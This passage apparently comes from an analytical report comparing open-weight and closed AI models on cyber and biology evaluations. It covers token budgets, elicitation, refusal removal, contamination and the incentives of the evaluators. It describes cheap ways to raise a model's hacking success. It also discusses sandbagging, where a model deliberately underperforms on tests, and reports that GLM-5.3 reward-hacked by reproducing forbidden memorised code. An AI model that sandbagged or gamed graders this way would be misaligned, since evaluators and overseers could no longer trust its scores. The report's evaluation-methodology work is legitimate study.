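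Some flaws remained after the head start, including the unpublished Firefox flaw that GLM-5.3 kept finding and the 81 that OpenAI's restricted model found later. These don't show that the head start was wasted, because nobody knows how many more flaws would have remained without it. A better test would be to compare GLM-5.3's success rates on software as it stood in April and as it stood in August.

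The value of the interval also depends on how quickly fixes reach a product's users. In the 143 days between the Mythos Preview announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, a browser with weekly updates could ship about 20 releases, while a router updated twice a year might get none.

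## Why tests can understate what open models can do

The intervals for GPT-5.3-Codex and Mythos Preview depend on test scores, and a score only shows what a model did with particular tools, instructions and limits. If better conditions would have raised an open-weight model's score, the model is more capable than its score suggests. But the lag is wrong only if the conditions held back the open-weight model more than the closed one. If they lowered both scores by ten points, the gap between the models would be unchanged.

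### Elicitation effort

AISI didn't adapt its set-up to open-weight models and acknowledged that it "likely slightly underestimates" them, but it did not estimate by how much.

Cheap adaptation can raise an open model's test score substantially. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), mostly from Princeton University, studied how much an attacker could improve a model with eight hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, for under $36. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, and tested it on hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. With a standard scaffold, the model succeeded in 58% of its attempts at 36 test puzzles. Adaptation within the small computing budget raised this to at least 81%, without help from experts or stronger models.

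| Method | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Lets the model try again from the start | Large gains that shrink with each extra try |
| Longer attempts | Allows more commands per try | Large gains, until the model starts repeating one command |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model rewrite its instructions after a failure | The largest gain for the money |
| Self-training | Trains the model on 33 of its own successful attempts | Better scores on new puzzles, but less varied attempts after long training |
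| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign the scaffold it works in | A better scaffold, with erratic progress along the way |

Much of the gain comes from giving the model more chances. If the model had a 58% chance on every puzzle, two independent tries would solve 82% of them. Real puzzles differ in difficulty, so reaching 82% would take more tries, but the 40% gain still comes partly from repeated attempts. Extra tries help much less against a live login page that locks the account after a few failures. In that case the attacker has to improve the model beforehand, which Wei and colleagues found more expensive.

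Work from 2026 supports the general finding but not the 40% figure. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) reports that when closed models could submit more than one answer, their best submissions scored 6 to 17 points higher than their first on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. In *beyond fable*, the security consultancy SRLabs tested models on two codebases and found that a well-structured process improved every model, including small open-weight ones, though it had not confirmed that all the reported flaws were real. The 40% figure comes from testing an old model on easy puzzles. OpenAI's much more expensive retraining of gpt-oss for hacking barely raised its score on professional-level tasks.

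Better prompts and scaffolds help closed models too, so they change the lag only if evaluators have adapted their set-ups to closed models more than to open ones. That could easily happen by accident, because evaluators have spent most of their time on closed models. The same settings can also affect models very unevenly. The changes in the correction by Japan's AI Safety Institute multiplied GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score by almost 14 and GLM-5.2's by only 1.2.

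For GLM-5.2, at least, tests probably understate cyber ability only slightly. AISI, CAISI and Irregular all placed it close to Claude Opus 4.6, and one badly chosen setting is unlikely to have affected three separate set-ups in the same way. All three could still understate its ability if none of the set-ups suited it well. Lebovic's result, in which the older GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on ten penetration tests, is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

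### Token budgets

A model that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it was close to solving it. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, closed models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

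s(T) ≈ s(T₀) + b × log₂(T / T₀)

Here s(T) is the success rate with a budget of T tokens, T₀ is a smaller starting budget, and b is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 percentage points.

McFadyen and colleagues checked whether the budgets were large enough by measuring how steeply each score was still rising at the limit. They converted the gain from the last doubling of tokens into points per tenfold increase, and counted a curve as flat if the result was below one point. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten closed models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off,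 apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too weak to get further and a newer version of Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

Opus 4.6, one of the three still improving, averaged 16 of the 32 steps with 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model finished the range on less than 30 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have understated the strongest models as well, including Mythos Preview, which completed the attack three times in April.

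Larger token budgets also make progress look faster. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. For the best models, that length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

These effects could lengthen or shorten the measured lag. If closed models are improving faster than small budgets suggest, a given gap in ability represents fewer months. But if the best closed models use extra tokens better than open-weight ones, larger budgets also widen the gap. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the American AI safety non-profit MIRI, supports the second possibility. MIRI found that models trained with more computing power gain more from each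 extra token on hard, long tasks. It estimates that a developer who trains with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as many tokens when running the model to compensate, and that extra tokens eventually stop helping.

On AISI's short hacking tasks, the lag didn't change with a larger budget, so small budgets there seem to understate about equally what both kinds of model can do.

A token limit also doesn't account for price. Using 100 million tokens cost $85 with Opus 4.6. The same money would buy about 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2 or 7.1 billion from DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker with a fixed budget could run open-weight models for far longer than the test allowed. The extra tokens would do little for GLM-5.2 if it stalled at step 11 because it lacked the skill to continue.

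Token budgets matter less for some written tests. McFadyen and colleagues found that closed models gained only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, when the limit rose from 16,000 tokens to 10 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, they gained about 8 points between 64,000 tokens and 5 million, even without being told whether their answers were right. Reflection AI cut off its biology answers at about 65,000 tokens, so some of its scores may be a few points too low. The effect is probably smaller than 8 points, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct.

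### Did the limit cut Kimi K3 short?

One objection to Kimi K3's result on The Last Ones is that the model uses a lot of tokens, so the limit of 100 million stopped it before it had shown its full ability. AISI's limit counts everything the model reads and writes, and a model rereads its working history at every step, so a budget of 100 million tokens allows much less work than it sounds.

Suppose a model carries a history of 100,000 tokens and writes 1,000 tokens per step. Each step uses 101,000 tokens, so the budget lasts about 990 steps, in which the model writes only about a million tokens. If it writes three times as much per step, it still gets about 970 steps. Long-winded reasoning therefore reduces the number of steps very little under AISI's rule, unless it also makes the history longer. The rule would put K3 at a disadvantage mainly if K3 needed more steps than other models or kept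 longer histories.

CAISI's rule for its capture-the-flag tasks is harder on a model that writes a lot. It counts all the text the model writes, 23% of the new text it reads, and another 2% of everything it reads, including repeats. If each step also brings 1,000 tokens of new output from the computer, a budget of a million weighted tokens lasts about 310 steps for the concise model and 190 for the long-winded one.

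K3 probably completed fewer steps on The Last Ones because of the token limit, but the limit also held back closed models, including Opus 4.6. With the same limit, K3 averaged 17 steps, just above Opus 4.6's 16 and below Mythos Preview's 22 in April. A higher limit would improve K3's rank only if K3 gained more from the extra tokens than the closed models did.

K3 also trailed in tests with other limits. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI limited ExploitBench to 300 messages per task, regardless of their length. If UK AISI and CAISI used the same rule for K3, a token limit doesn't explain why it never completed an exploit. Irregular ran K3 on its own servers, and its tests included FrontierCyber, a set of open-ended searches for flaws in real software. K3 made progress but produced no verified result, and Irregular concluded that the strongest closed models were still clearly ahead on the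 hardest tests. Rerunning The Last Ones with several hundred million tokens would show how much of the remaining gap is due to the token limit.

### Serving, compression and prompts

Evaluators have to set up open-weight models themselves, whereas developers run closed models for them. Any setup mistake an evaluator makes therefore lowers only the open-weight model's score, which can lengthen the measured lag behind closed models.

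CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed format that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16. For a model with about 700 billion parameters, that cuts the file from 1.4 terabytes to 0.7. Rounding the parameters to fit makes each calculation slightly less exact. Z.ai's own customers seem to get the same format, though anyone with enough hardware can run the full version.

CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, which makes a serious fault unlikely. These matching results are weaker evidence that compression does no harm at all. CAISI's margin of error on GPQA is about four points either way, and both tests consist of short questions that the model nearly always gets right. A small loss of accuracy could go unnoticed on these tests but matter in a hacking attempt with hundreds of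 steps.

Prompts can have a larger effect. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence estimate. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on the three competitions, level with the American models. A drop of that size would have put it below every other model in CAISI's comparison on all three, with no change in its mathematical ability.

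CAISI also used the settings Z.ai recommends for preserving the model's reasoning between steps. Japan's AI Safety Institute had to correct a setting of this kind for GLM-5.3. Evaluators can avoid most of these mistakes by following the developer's instructions and reproducing the developer's published results. Scores from a hosting company that nobody has checked in this way are less reliable.

### Refusals

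CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards but left every model's trained refusals in place. Anyone with the weights can remove these refusals at low cost and with little loss of ability. When an open-weight model refuses test tasks, its score therefore understates what a determined user could get from it.

Refusals had little effect in the cyber tests. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 attempted the exploit tasks the institutes set, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by trying again.

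Refusals distort biology scores more, and they often lower the closed model's score. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and answers a share a of the rest correctly, its score with refusals counted as errors is a(1 − r). If it had answered every question, its score would have been between a(1 − r), if it got all the refused questions wrong, and a(1 − r) + r, if it got them all right.

GPT-5.2 scores between 47% and 63% on SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, depending on how refusals are counted, so Kimi K3, which scored 47.9%, could be level with it or 15 points behind. When the closed model refuses more often, counting refusals as errors makes the open model's lag look shorter than it is. The fairest comparison would use versions of both models that don't refuse, but outsiders can make such a version only of the open-weight model.

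### Improvement after release

Further training can soon make a published score out of date, as Z.ai showed with GLM-5.3 less than two months after CAISI published its results for GLM-5.2. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since 16 June, 2.3 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anyone with enough computing power, suitable practice tasks and Z.ai's skill could have started the same training that day. So the 4.7 months that GLM-5.3 took to match Mythos Preview at building exploits partly reflect how long Z.ai took to do that training.

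Few groups could retrain a model of that size. Wei and colleagues' self-training was cheap because their model was more than 20 times smaller. For most users, the gains after release will come from better scaffolds, combining models, and lower prices. If token prices fell tenfold, the same money would buy 3.3 more doublings of the token budget. In AISI's example, that would add about 18 percentage points to the success rate, provided the score was still rising.

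Closed models also benefit from better scaffolds and lower prices, and their developers keep training them. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May finished The Last Ones twice as often as the April version. But only Anthropic could make that improvement, and it can restrict or withdraw the improved version. Outsiders can keep improving an open-weight model for as long as someone has a copy. A low score is therefore less reliable over time for an open-weight model, and evaluators would need to repeat their tests as methods improve.

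### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this if it recognises a test and has learned in training that high scores lead to restrictions. A developer could also train a model to hide an ability from evaluators. Neither AISI nor CAISI describes a test for sandbagging in its assessment of GLM-5.2, so their results don't show whether it happened.

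Indirect evidence so far gives little reason to suspect that models hold back on tests. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA and AIME matched Z.ai's own, so the model doesn't seem to do worse whenever a government institute runs the test. But neither test measures a dangerous ability, and a model might hold back only on tests that do. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss is more relevant. Training a model to succeed at hacking should quickly bring out a skill it was hiding, and gpt-oss barely improved.

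Low scores can look deliberate when they aren't. In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 failed to call the scoring tool, which is roughly what a model hiding its ability might do. Its score rose after the institute corrected the settings, so the likely cause was the set-up.

Sandbagging would be easier to detect in an open-weight model, because any evaluator with enough computing power can retrain it and see whether its scores jump. Outside evaluators usually can't do that with a closed model and have to rely on its developer. If both kinds of model sandbagged equally, evaluators would be more likely to correct the open-weight model's score, and open-weight models' lag behind closed ones would look shorter than it was.

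## Why tests can overstate what open models can do, and evaluators' interests

A model can also score higher on a test than its ability warrants, most simply by remembering the answers. Researchers call it contamination when a test's questions or answers have appeared in a model's training data. Scores alone rarely reveal it, because automatic grading gives the same credit whether the model recalled an answer or reasoned its way to it.

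### Memorised code

The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The company then reviewed the transcripts with the help of an AI agent. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result, Help Net Security reports.

Memorization is especially useful for finding planted flaws. Popular source code appears many times in training data, so a model may be able to reproduce parts of it almost word for word. Suppose a program checks the length of a message before copying it, and the evaluators delete the check. A model that has memorized the original can find the flaw by noticing the missing line, without working out that a long message would overflow the space set aside for it.

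The 80% of successes that involved recall still have some value as evidence. In some runs the recalled code gave an early clue, and in others it supported a conclusion the model had already reached. If 50 of 100 runs succeeded and recall played a part in 40 of them, the success rate without recall could be from 10% to 50%. Planting the same kinds of flaw in code written after the model's training would narrow that range.

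Evaluators often cut a model off from the internet so that it can't look up answers. This doesn't remove memorised code, which is stored in the weights the model needs to run.

Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so the finding doesn't by itself mean that open-weight models are further behind than they seem. But Help Net Security gives no percentage for the closed models. If GLM-5.3 depends on recall more than closed models do, tests with planted flaws make the gap look smaller than it is.

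In separate tests, Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so word for word and reached correct answers that way. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, or earning credit for a task in a way that defeats its purpose. Z.ai had tried to prevent reward hacking in training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company counted an automatic grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. A grader can pass that check and still reward a correct answer copied from memory, because the check covers only the answer. Irregular advises anyone using the model to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its results.

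Contamination could also have raised GLM-5.2's scores in CAISI's cyber assessment. Both main benchmarks, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, are public, so the training data may have included solutions to some of the puzzles or accounts of the browser flaws. CAISI's private capability test of the model covers software engineering rather than cyber skills.

Memory can't explain the Firefox attacks, however, because Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights before Mozilla shipped any of the six versions that Epoch AI used. The model may have known Firefox's source code well, but a real attacker would get the same benefit. If nobody has discovered a flaw, the remembered code contains it too, so comparing that code with the version under attack wouldn't reveal it.

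### Public benchmarks and private ones

Developers choose which scores to publish, and they can train on tasks that resemble public tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did much worse on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, than their developers' claims implied.

The table compares CAISI's own scores on PortBench, a private test, and SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of software repair tasks. The last column gives the closed model's odds of success divided by the open-weight model's, first on SWE-Bench Verified and then on PortBench. Odds give a fairer comparison than percentage points because a gap of a few points means more near the top of the scale than in the middle.

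| Open-weight and closed model | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench | Odds ratio, public then private |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 | 74% and 79% | 44% and 60% | 1.3, then 1.9 |
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 | 75.3% and 87.1% | 41.7% and 60.7% | 2.2, then 2.2 |
| GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 | 75.3% and 81.0% | 41.7% and 78.0% | 1.4, then 5.0 |

The ratios are rough, since PortBench measures the share of test cases that a rewritten program passes. Even so, the comparison with GPT-5.5 suggests that GLM-5.2's public score greatly overstates its ability, while the comparison with Opus 4.8 suggests that the score doesn't overstate it at all.

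The difference comes from the closed models. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test but trailed it by 17 on the private one. Either Opus 4.8 also benefited from familiarity with public tasks, or PortBench depends on a skill in which GPT-5.5 is unusually strong. A single private test can't distinguish between these explanations, but evaluators could do so by writing new tasks with the same method as a public benchmark. These would require the same skills, so any drop in score would mostly reflect familiarity with the public tasks.

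Outsiders may also have seen tasks from a private test. ARC-AGI-2, the abstract-reasoning test on which V4 Pro also trailed, uses a "semi-private" set of tasks, which CAISI says a limited number of third parties may have seen.

Early reports tend to repeat the more favourable assessments of a model. Nine days after GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described the model's ability to carry out tasks as rivalling that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI published a less favourable assessment thirteen days later.

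Private tests don't always lower an open-weight model's standing. Lebovic ran models through ten penetration-test scenarios that use unpublished flaws, and GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6. Qwen 3.5, an Alibaba model with 397 billion parameters, did far worse on the same scenarios than its public scores had suggested. But a small Qwen 3.6 model, one generation newer and able to run on a laptop in compressed form, beat Opus 4.6 on some of them. It would therefore be a mistake to mark down every open-weight model's public scores by a fixed amount.

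### What the tests leave out

A model can earn its score without cheating and still fail in a real attack, because the tests remove some of the obstacles. ExploitBench supplies the flaw, The Last Ones starts the model inside the network, and Irregular counted a scenario as completed if GLM-5.3 succeeded once. These are sensible ways to measure one skill at a time, but they make "completed an attack" sound more alarming than it should.

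Defenders matter most for a model that succeeds only occasionally. Suppose an attacker keeps running a model against one network until a run succeeds or the defenders notice a failed run and shut the attacker out. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the defenders notice each failed run with probability d, the attacker's chance of eventual success is

p / (p + d(1 − p))

Taking the July results on The Last Ones as true rates, 10% for Kimi K3 and 70% for the best American model, gives the following chances:

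| Chance that defenders notice a failed run | Model that succeeds 10% of the time | Model that succeeds 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 96% |
| 50% | 18% | 82% |

Without defenders, the two models are equally dangerous in the hands of an attacker who keeps trying. Against fairly alert defenders, the stronger model is more than four times as likely to get through. A range without defenders therefore overstates the threat from an unreliable open-weight model more than the threat from a reliable closed one. The formula assumes that runs are independent and that the attacker has only one target. A criminal who doesn't care which company they breach can try many poorly monitored ones, and a 10% success rate may be enough for that.

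Cost is another obstacle, and Tom's Hardware argues that Anthropic understated it. Anthropic's figure of $20.40 for a Chrome exploit is based on Z.ai's prices for a hosted model, and Z.ai could in principle block the customer. An attacker who wanted to avoid being blocked would need private hardware. Tom's Hardware estimates that eight Nvidia H200 chips would rent for about $30 an hour, so generating 100 million tokens at 100 tokens a second would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422.

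That estimate is probably much too high. It assumes that the eight chips handle one request at a time, whereas servers normally process many at once. It also counts every token as newly written text, but most tokens in a long attack are old text that the model rereads, which takes far less computing. The article gives the size of GLM-5.3's weights as 306 gigabytes, which fits the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash much better. Epoch AI's figure of about $1,000 for each Firefox version is a better guide to the cost of a complete attack, although Epoch also used a provider's service.

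Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3-Flash took Anthropic 2,200 hours of chip time and cost an estimated $4,400. Few attackers would have to pay this, because other developers had already published altered versions.

Written biology tests don't cover laboratory work, where Active Site's trial found no clear gain for novices. Even if a lag in months based on those tests is accurate, it may therefore be a poor measure of how soon the danger spreads.

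### Learning from closed models' answers

Abilities gained through distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, are real, because a model that learned to write exploits by copying can still write them. But a model's test scores become misleading if the copied answers cluster around the kinds of questions used in benchmarks. The model would then do well on the tests and worse on other tasks.

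In the summer of 2026, Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable as training data to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article doesn't report any evidence that he offered.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain K3's uneven results. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with hacking, so answers collected from Claude would contain little such help. K3 could therefore match Western models on general benchmarks but lack their skill at building exploits. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as a version of Fable 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards removed, available only to vetted organisations. Anyone copying the public version would have missed the material those safeguards block.

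K3 scored less than half the 76.2% average of the leading American models on ExploitBench, which fits the theory. The score also fits the simpler explanation that K3 was behind the frontier and that finishing exploits is a skill models gain late, as the closed GPT-5.5's results suggest.

K3's biology scores don't fit the theory as well. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on SecureBio's pathogen test. If newer Claude models refuse at a similar rate, a model trained mostly on their answers should also do poorly on that test. But Kimi K3 scored 60%, within one point of the best open-weight model. K3 could have learned the biology from scientific papers, so its score doesn't clear Moonshot of the accusation. The score does suggest that K3 won't necessarily be weak on topics where Claude refuses to answer.

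A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 claimed more generally that copies made without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic thinks this was true until a few months earlier but no longer holds reliably. His example is GLM-5.1, which was allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6 but beat it on his scenarios. A copy can overtake its original if its developer trains it further on tasks where success is easy to check, because the copy then learns from its own results. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.3 in this way.

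### What the evaluators stand to gain

Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open-weight models. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic is considering a stock-market listing and that closed developers are losing customers to models that are almost as capable, but it describes its suggestion about Anthropic's motives as speculation. Kumari reports that Anthropic wants governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including future successors to GLM-5.3. Such a rule could slow rivals like Z.ai.

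On the other hand, a company that wanted only to protect its sales would be unlikely to announce that a free model builds exploits almost as often as its own restricted one. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

OpenAI also sells closed models, but in 2025 it had a reason to play down the danger of an open-weight model because it wanted to publish gpt-oss. The retrained gpt-oss fell further below o3 in OpenAI's own biology tests than in SecureBio's.

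Z.ai has an obvious reason to advertise high scores. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of about $7 billion, and by 17 July it was worth $65 billion, according to CAISI. That is about 620 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million, so investors are paying for what they expect of future models. Z.ai published no cyber benchmark scores for GLM-5.2, but two months later it put cyber ability in the title of its GLM-5.3 announcement.

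But not all of the figures Z.ai published were flattering. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's result that GLM-5.3 solved 105 ExploitGym tasks within two hours and Anthropic's Mythos 5 solved 181. The two-hour figure allows a fairer comparison with the older Mythos Preview, which exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks in the same time. GLM-5.3's success rate was 12.1%, about 70% of Mythos Preview's 17.5%. If Z.ai also counted tasks solved through unintended flaws, that 70% falls to about half. Z.ai's own data therefore put GLM-5.3 further behind Mythos Preview than Anthropic's ExploitBench result did.

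Z.ai and Anthropic both benefit if GLM-5.3 seems very good at hacking, Z.ai because it sells the model and Anthropic because the danger supports its case for safeguards. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between parties who would benefit from different results.

CAISI is part of the American government, and its charts plot American and Chinese models as separate lines. It is hard to predict which way this would bias its results, because a long Chinese lag makes American industry look good, while a short one strengthens the case for restrictions on China. CAISI has published lags of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and four months for GLM-5.3. According to Kumari, the four-month figure comes from an aggregate of CAISI's cyber benchmarks, and the comparison included some American systems that only vetted users could access.

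CAISI has been accused of picking tests that favour American models. It replies that it fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing any results for V4 Pro. It also ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the developer's score on GPQA. These points respond well to the suspicion that it chose tests after seeing the results or set the model up badly. They don't rule out that its staff expected Chinese models to be weak on certain kinds of test when they chose the set. The dispute over how to convert the scores into months is separate.

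Britain's AISI doesn't sell anything, but it needs closed developers to cooperate before it can test their models with safeguards switched off. It still reported that the gap between open-weight and closed models is shrinking, which is unwelcome news for companies that charge for access.

Irregular, Vals AI and Booz Allen sell security testing or advice, and frightening results presumably bring in customers. Irregular nonetheless reported that GLM-5.2 completed none of the company's attack scenarios and had no successes in open-ended research on real targets. Irregular's finding about recalled code also undermines its own flaw-finding test.

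Vals's chief executive pointed out that cheap models help defenders too. This is a balanced point, but it is also useful to a firm whose customers are choosing between models. Booz Allen's index is weak evidence regardless of the firm's motives.

Semgrep, another security company, published *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* (2026) on the day Z.ai announced the model. The weights weren't public yet, so Semgrep must have used a version hosted by someone else. Semgrep measured how well models detect real flaws in open-source code, with the same benchmark it had used all year, so later models are more likely than earlier ones to have been trained on information about those flaws.

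The non-profit SaferAI has no model or testing service to promote in the same way, but it was founded to reduce AI risk, so it has its own reasons to publicise that risk. The Next Web reports that SaferAI estimated GLM-5.2 was a few months behind on cyber and biology tasks. This is close to the government institutes' estimates.

### Which findings others can check

Public weights make some of these questions easier to settle, because anyone with the hardware can repeat a test on exactly the same model.

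| Finding | Who reported it | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 builds complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview | Anthropic and CAISI | GLM-5.3's results, yes. Mythos Preview's, only with Anthropic's permission |
| GLM-5.2 is close to Opus 4.6 on separate hacking tasks | AISI, CAISI and Irregular | Partly, because CAISI's main cyber benchmarks are public |
| Users can easily remove GLM-5.3's refusals | Anthropic, and developers who published altered versions | Yes |
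| V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 fall well behind on PortBench | CAISI | No, the test is private |
| GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios | Irregular, reported by Help Net Security | No, the scenarios are private |
| Recalled code contributed to about 80% of GLM-5.3's successes | Irregular, reported by Help Net Security | Only by planting new flaws and repeating the study |

Z.ai's ExploitBench score is the best example of a developer's claim that held up when outsiders checked it. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body that doesn't sell models, measured GLM-5.3 at 8.34 out of 16 (52%) after correcting its settings, close to the 54.4% Z.ai had claimed. The institute's corrected score for GLM-5.2 was 3.37 out of 16 (21%), almost exactly what CAISI found. Z.ai therefore doesn't seem to have exaggerated on this benchmark, although an accurate score on a public test can still overstate what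 the model would do on unfamiliar software.

The jump in exploit-building is also the finding with the widest support. It appeared in Anthropic's private test of binary exploitation as well as in the public benchmark, and in Epoch AI's Firefox study, which used flaws disclosed only after the weights were released. Anthropic's description of its own model, Mythos Preview, as a major advance also has outside support, since the model was around seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's cyber index.

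AISI, CAISI and Irregular all placed GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6, but they may share assumptions about how to run a model, because AISI has worked with Irregular on token budgets and with CAISI on Kimi K3. The same result from a Chinese or wholly unconnected evaluator would be stronger evidence than the same result from a fourth Western one.

Private tests keep their answers out of training data, but readers then have to trust the evaluator. If evaluators released old tasks after replacing them, outsiders could inspect what the scores had measured. CAISI has promised a fuller description of PortBench.

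Testing a closed model also makes the test questions less secret. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions. But CAISI had to send the questions through cloud services to test the OpenAI and Anthropic models. If any of them reached those companies' training data, later closed models would gain an advantage that open-weight models lacked, and the measured lag between the two would be longer than the real one.
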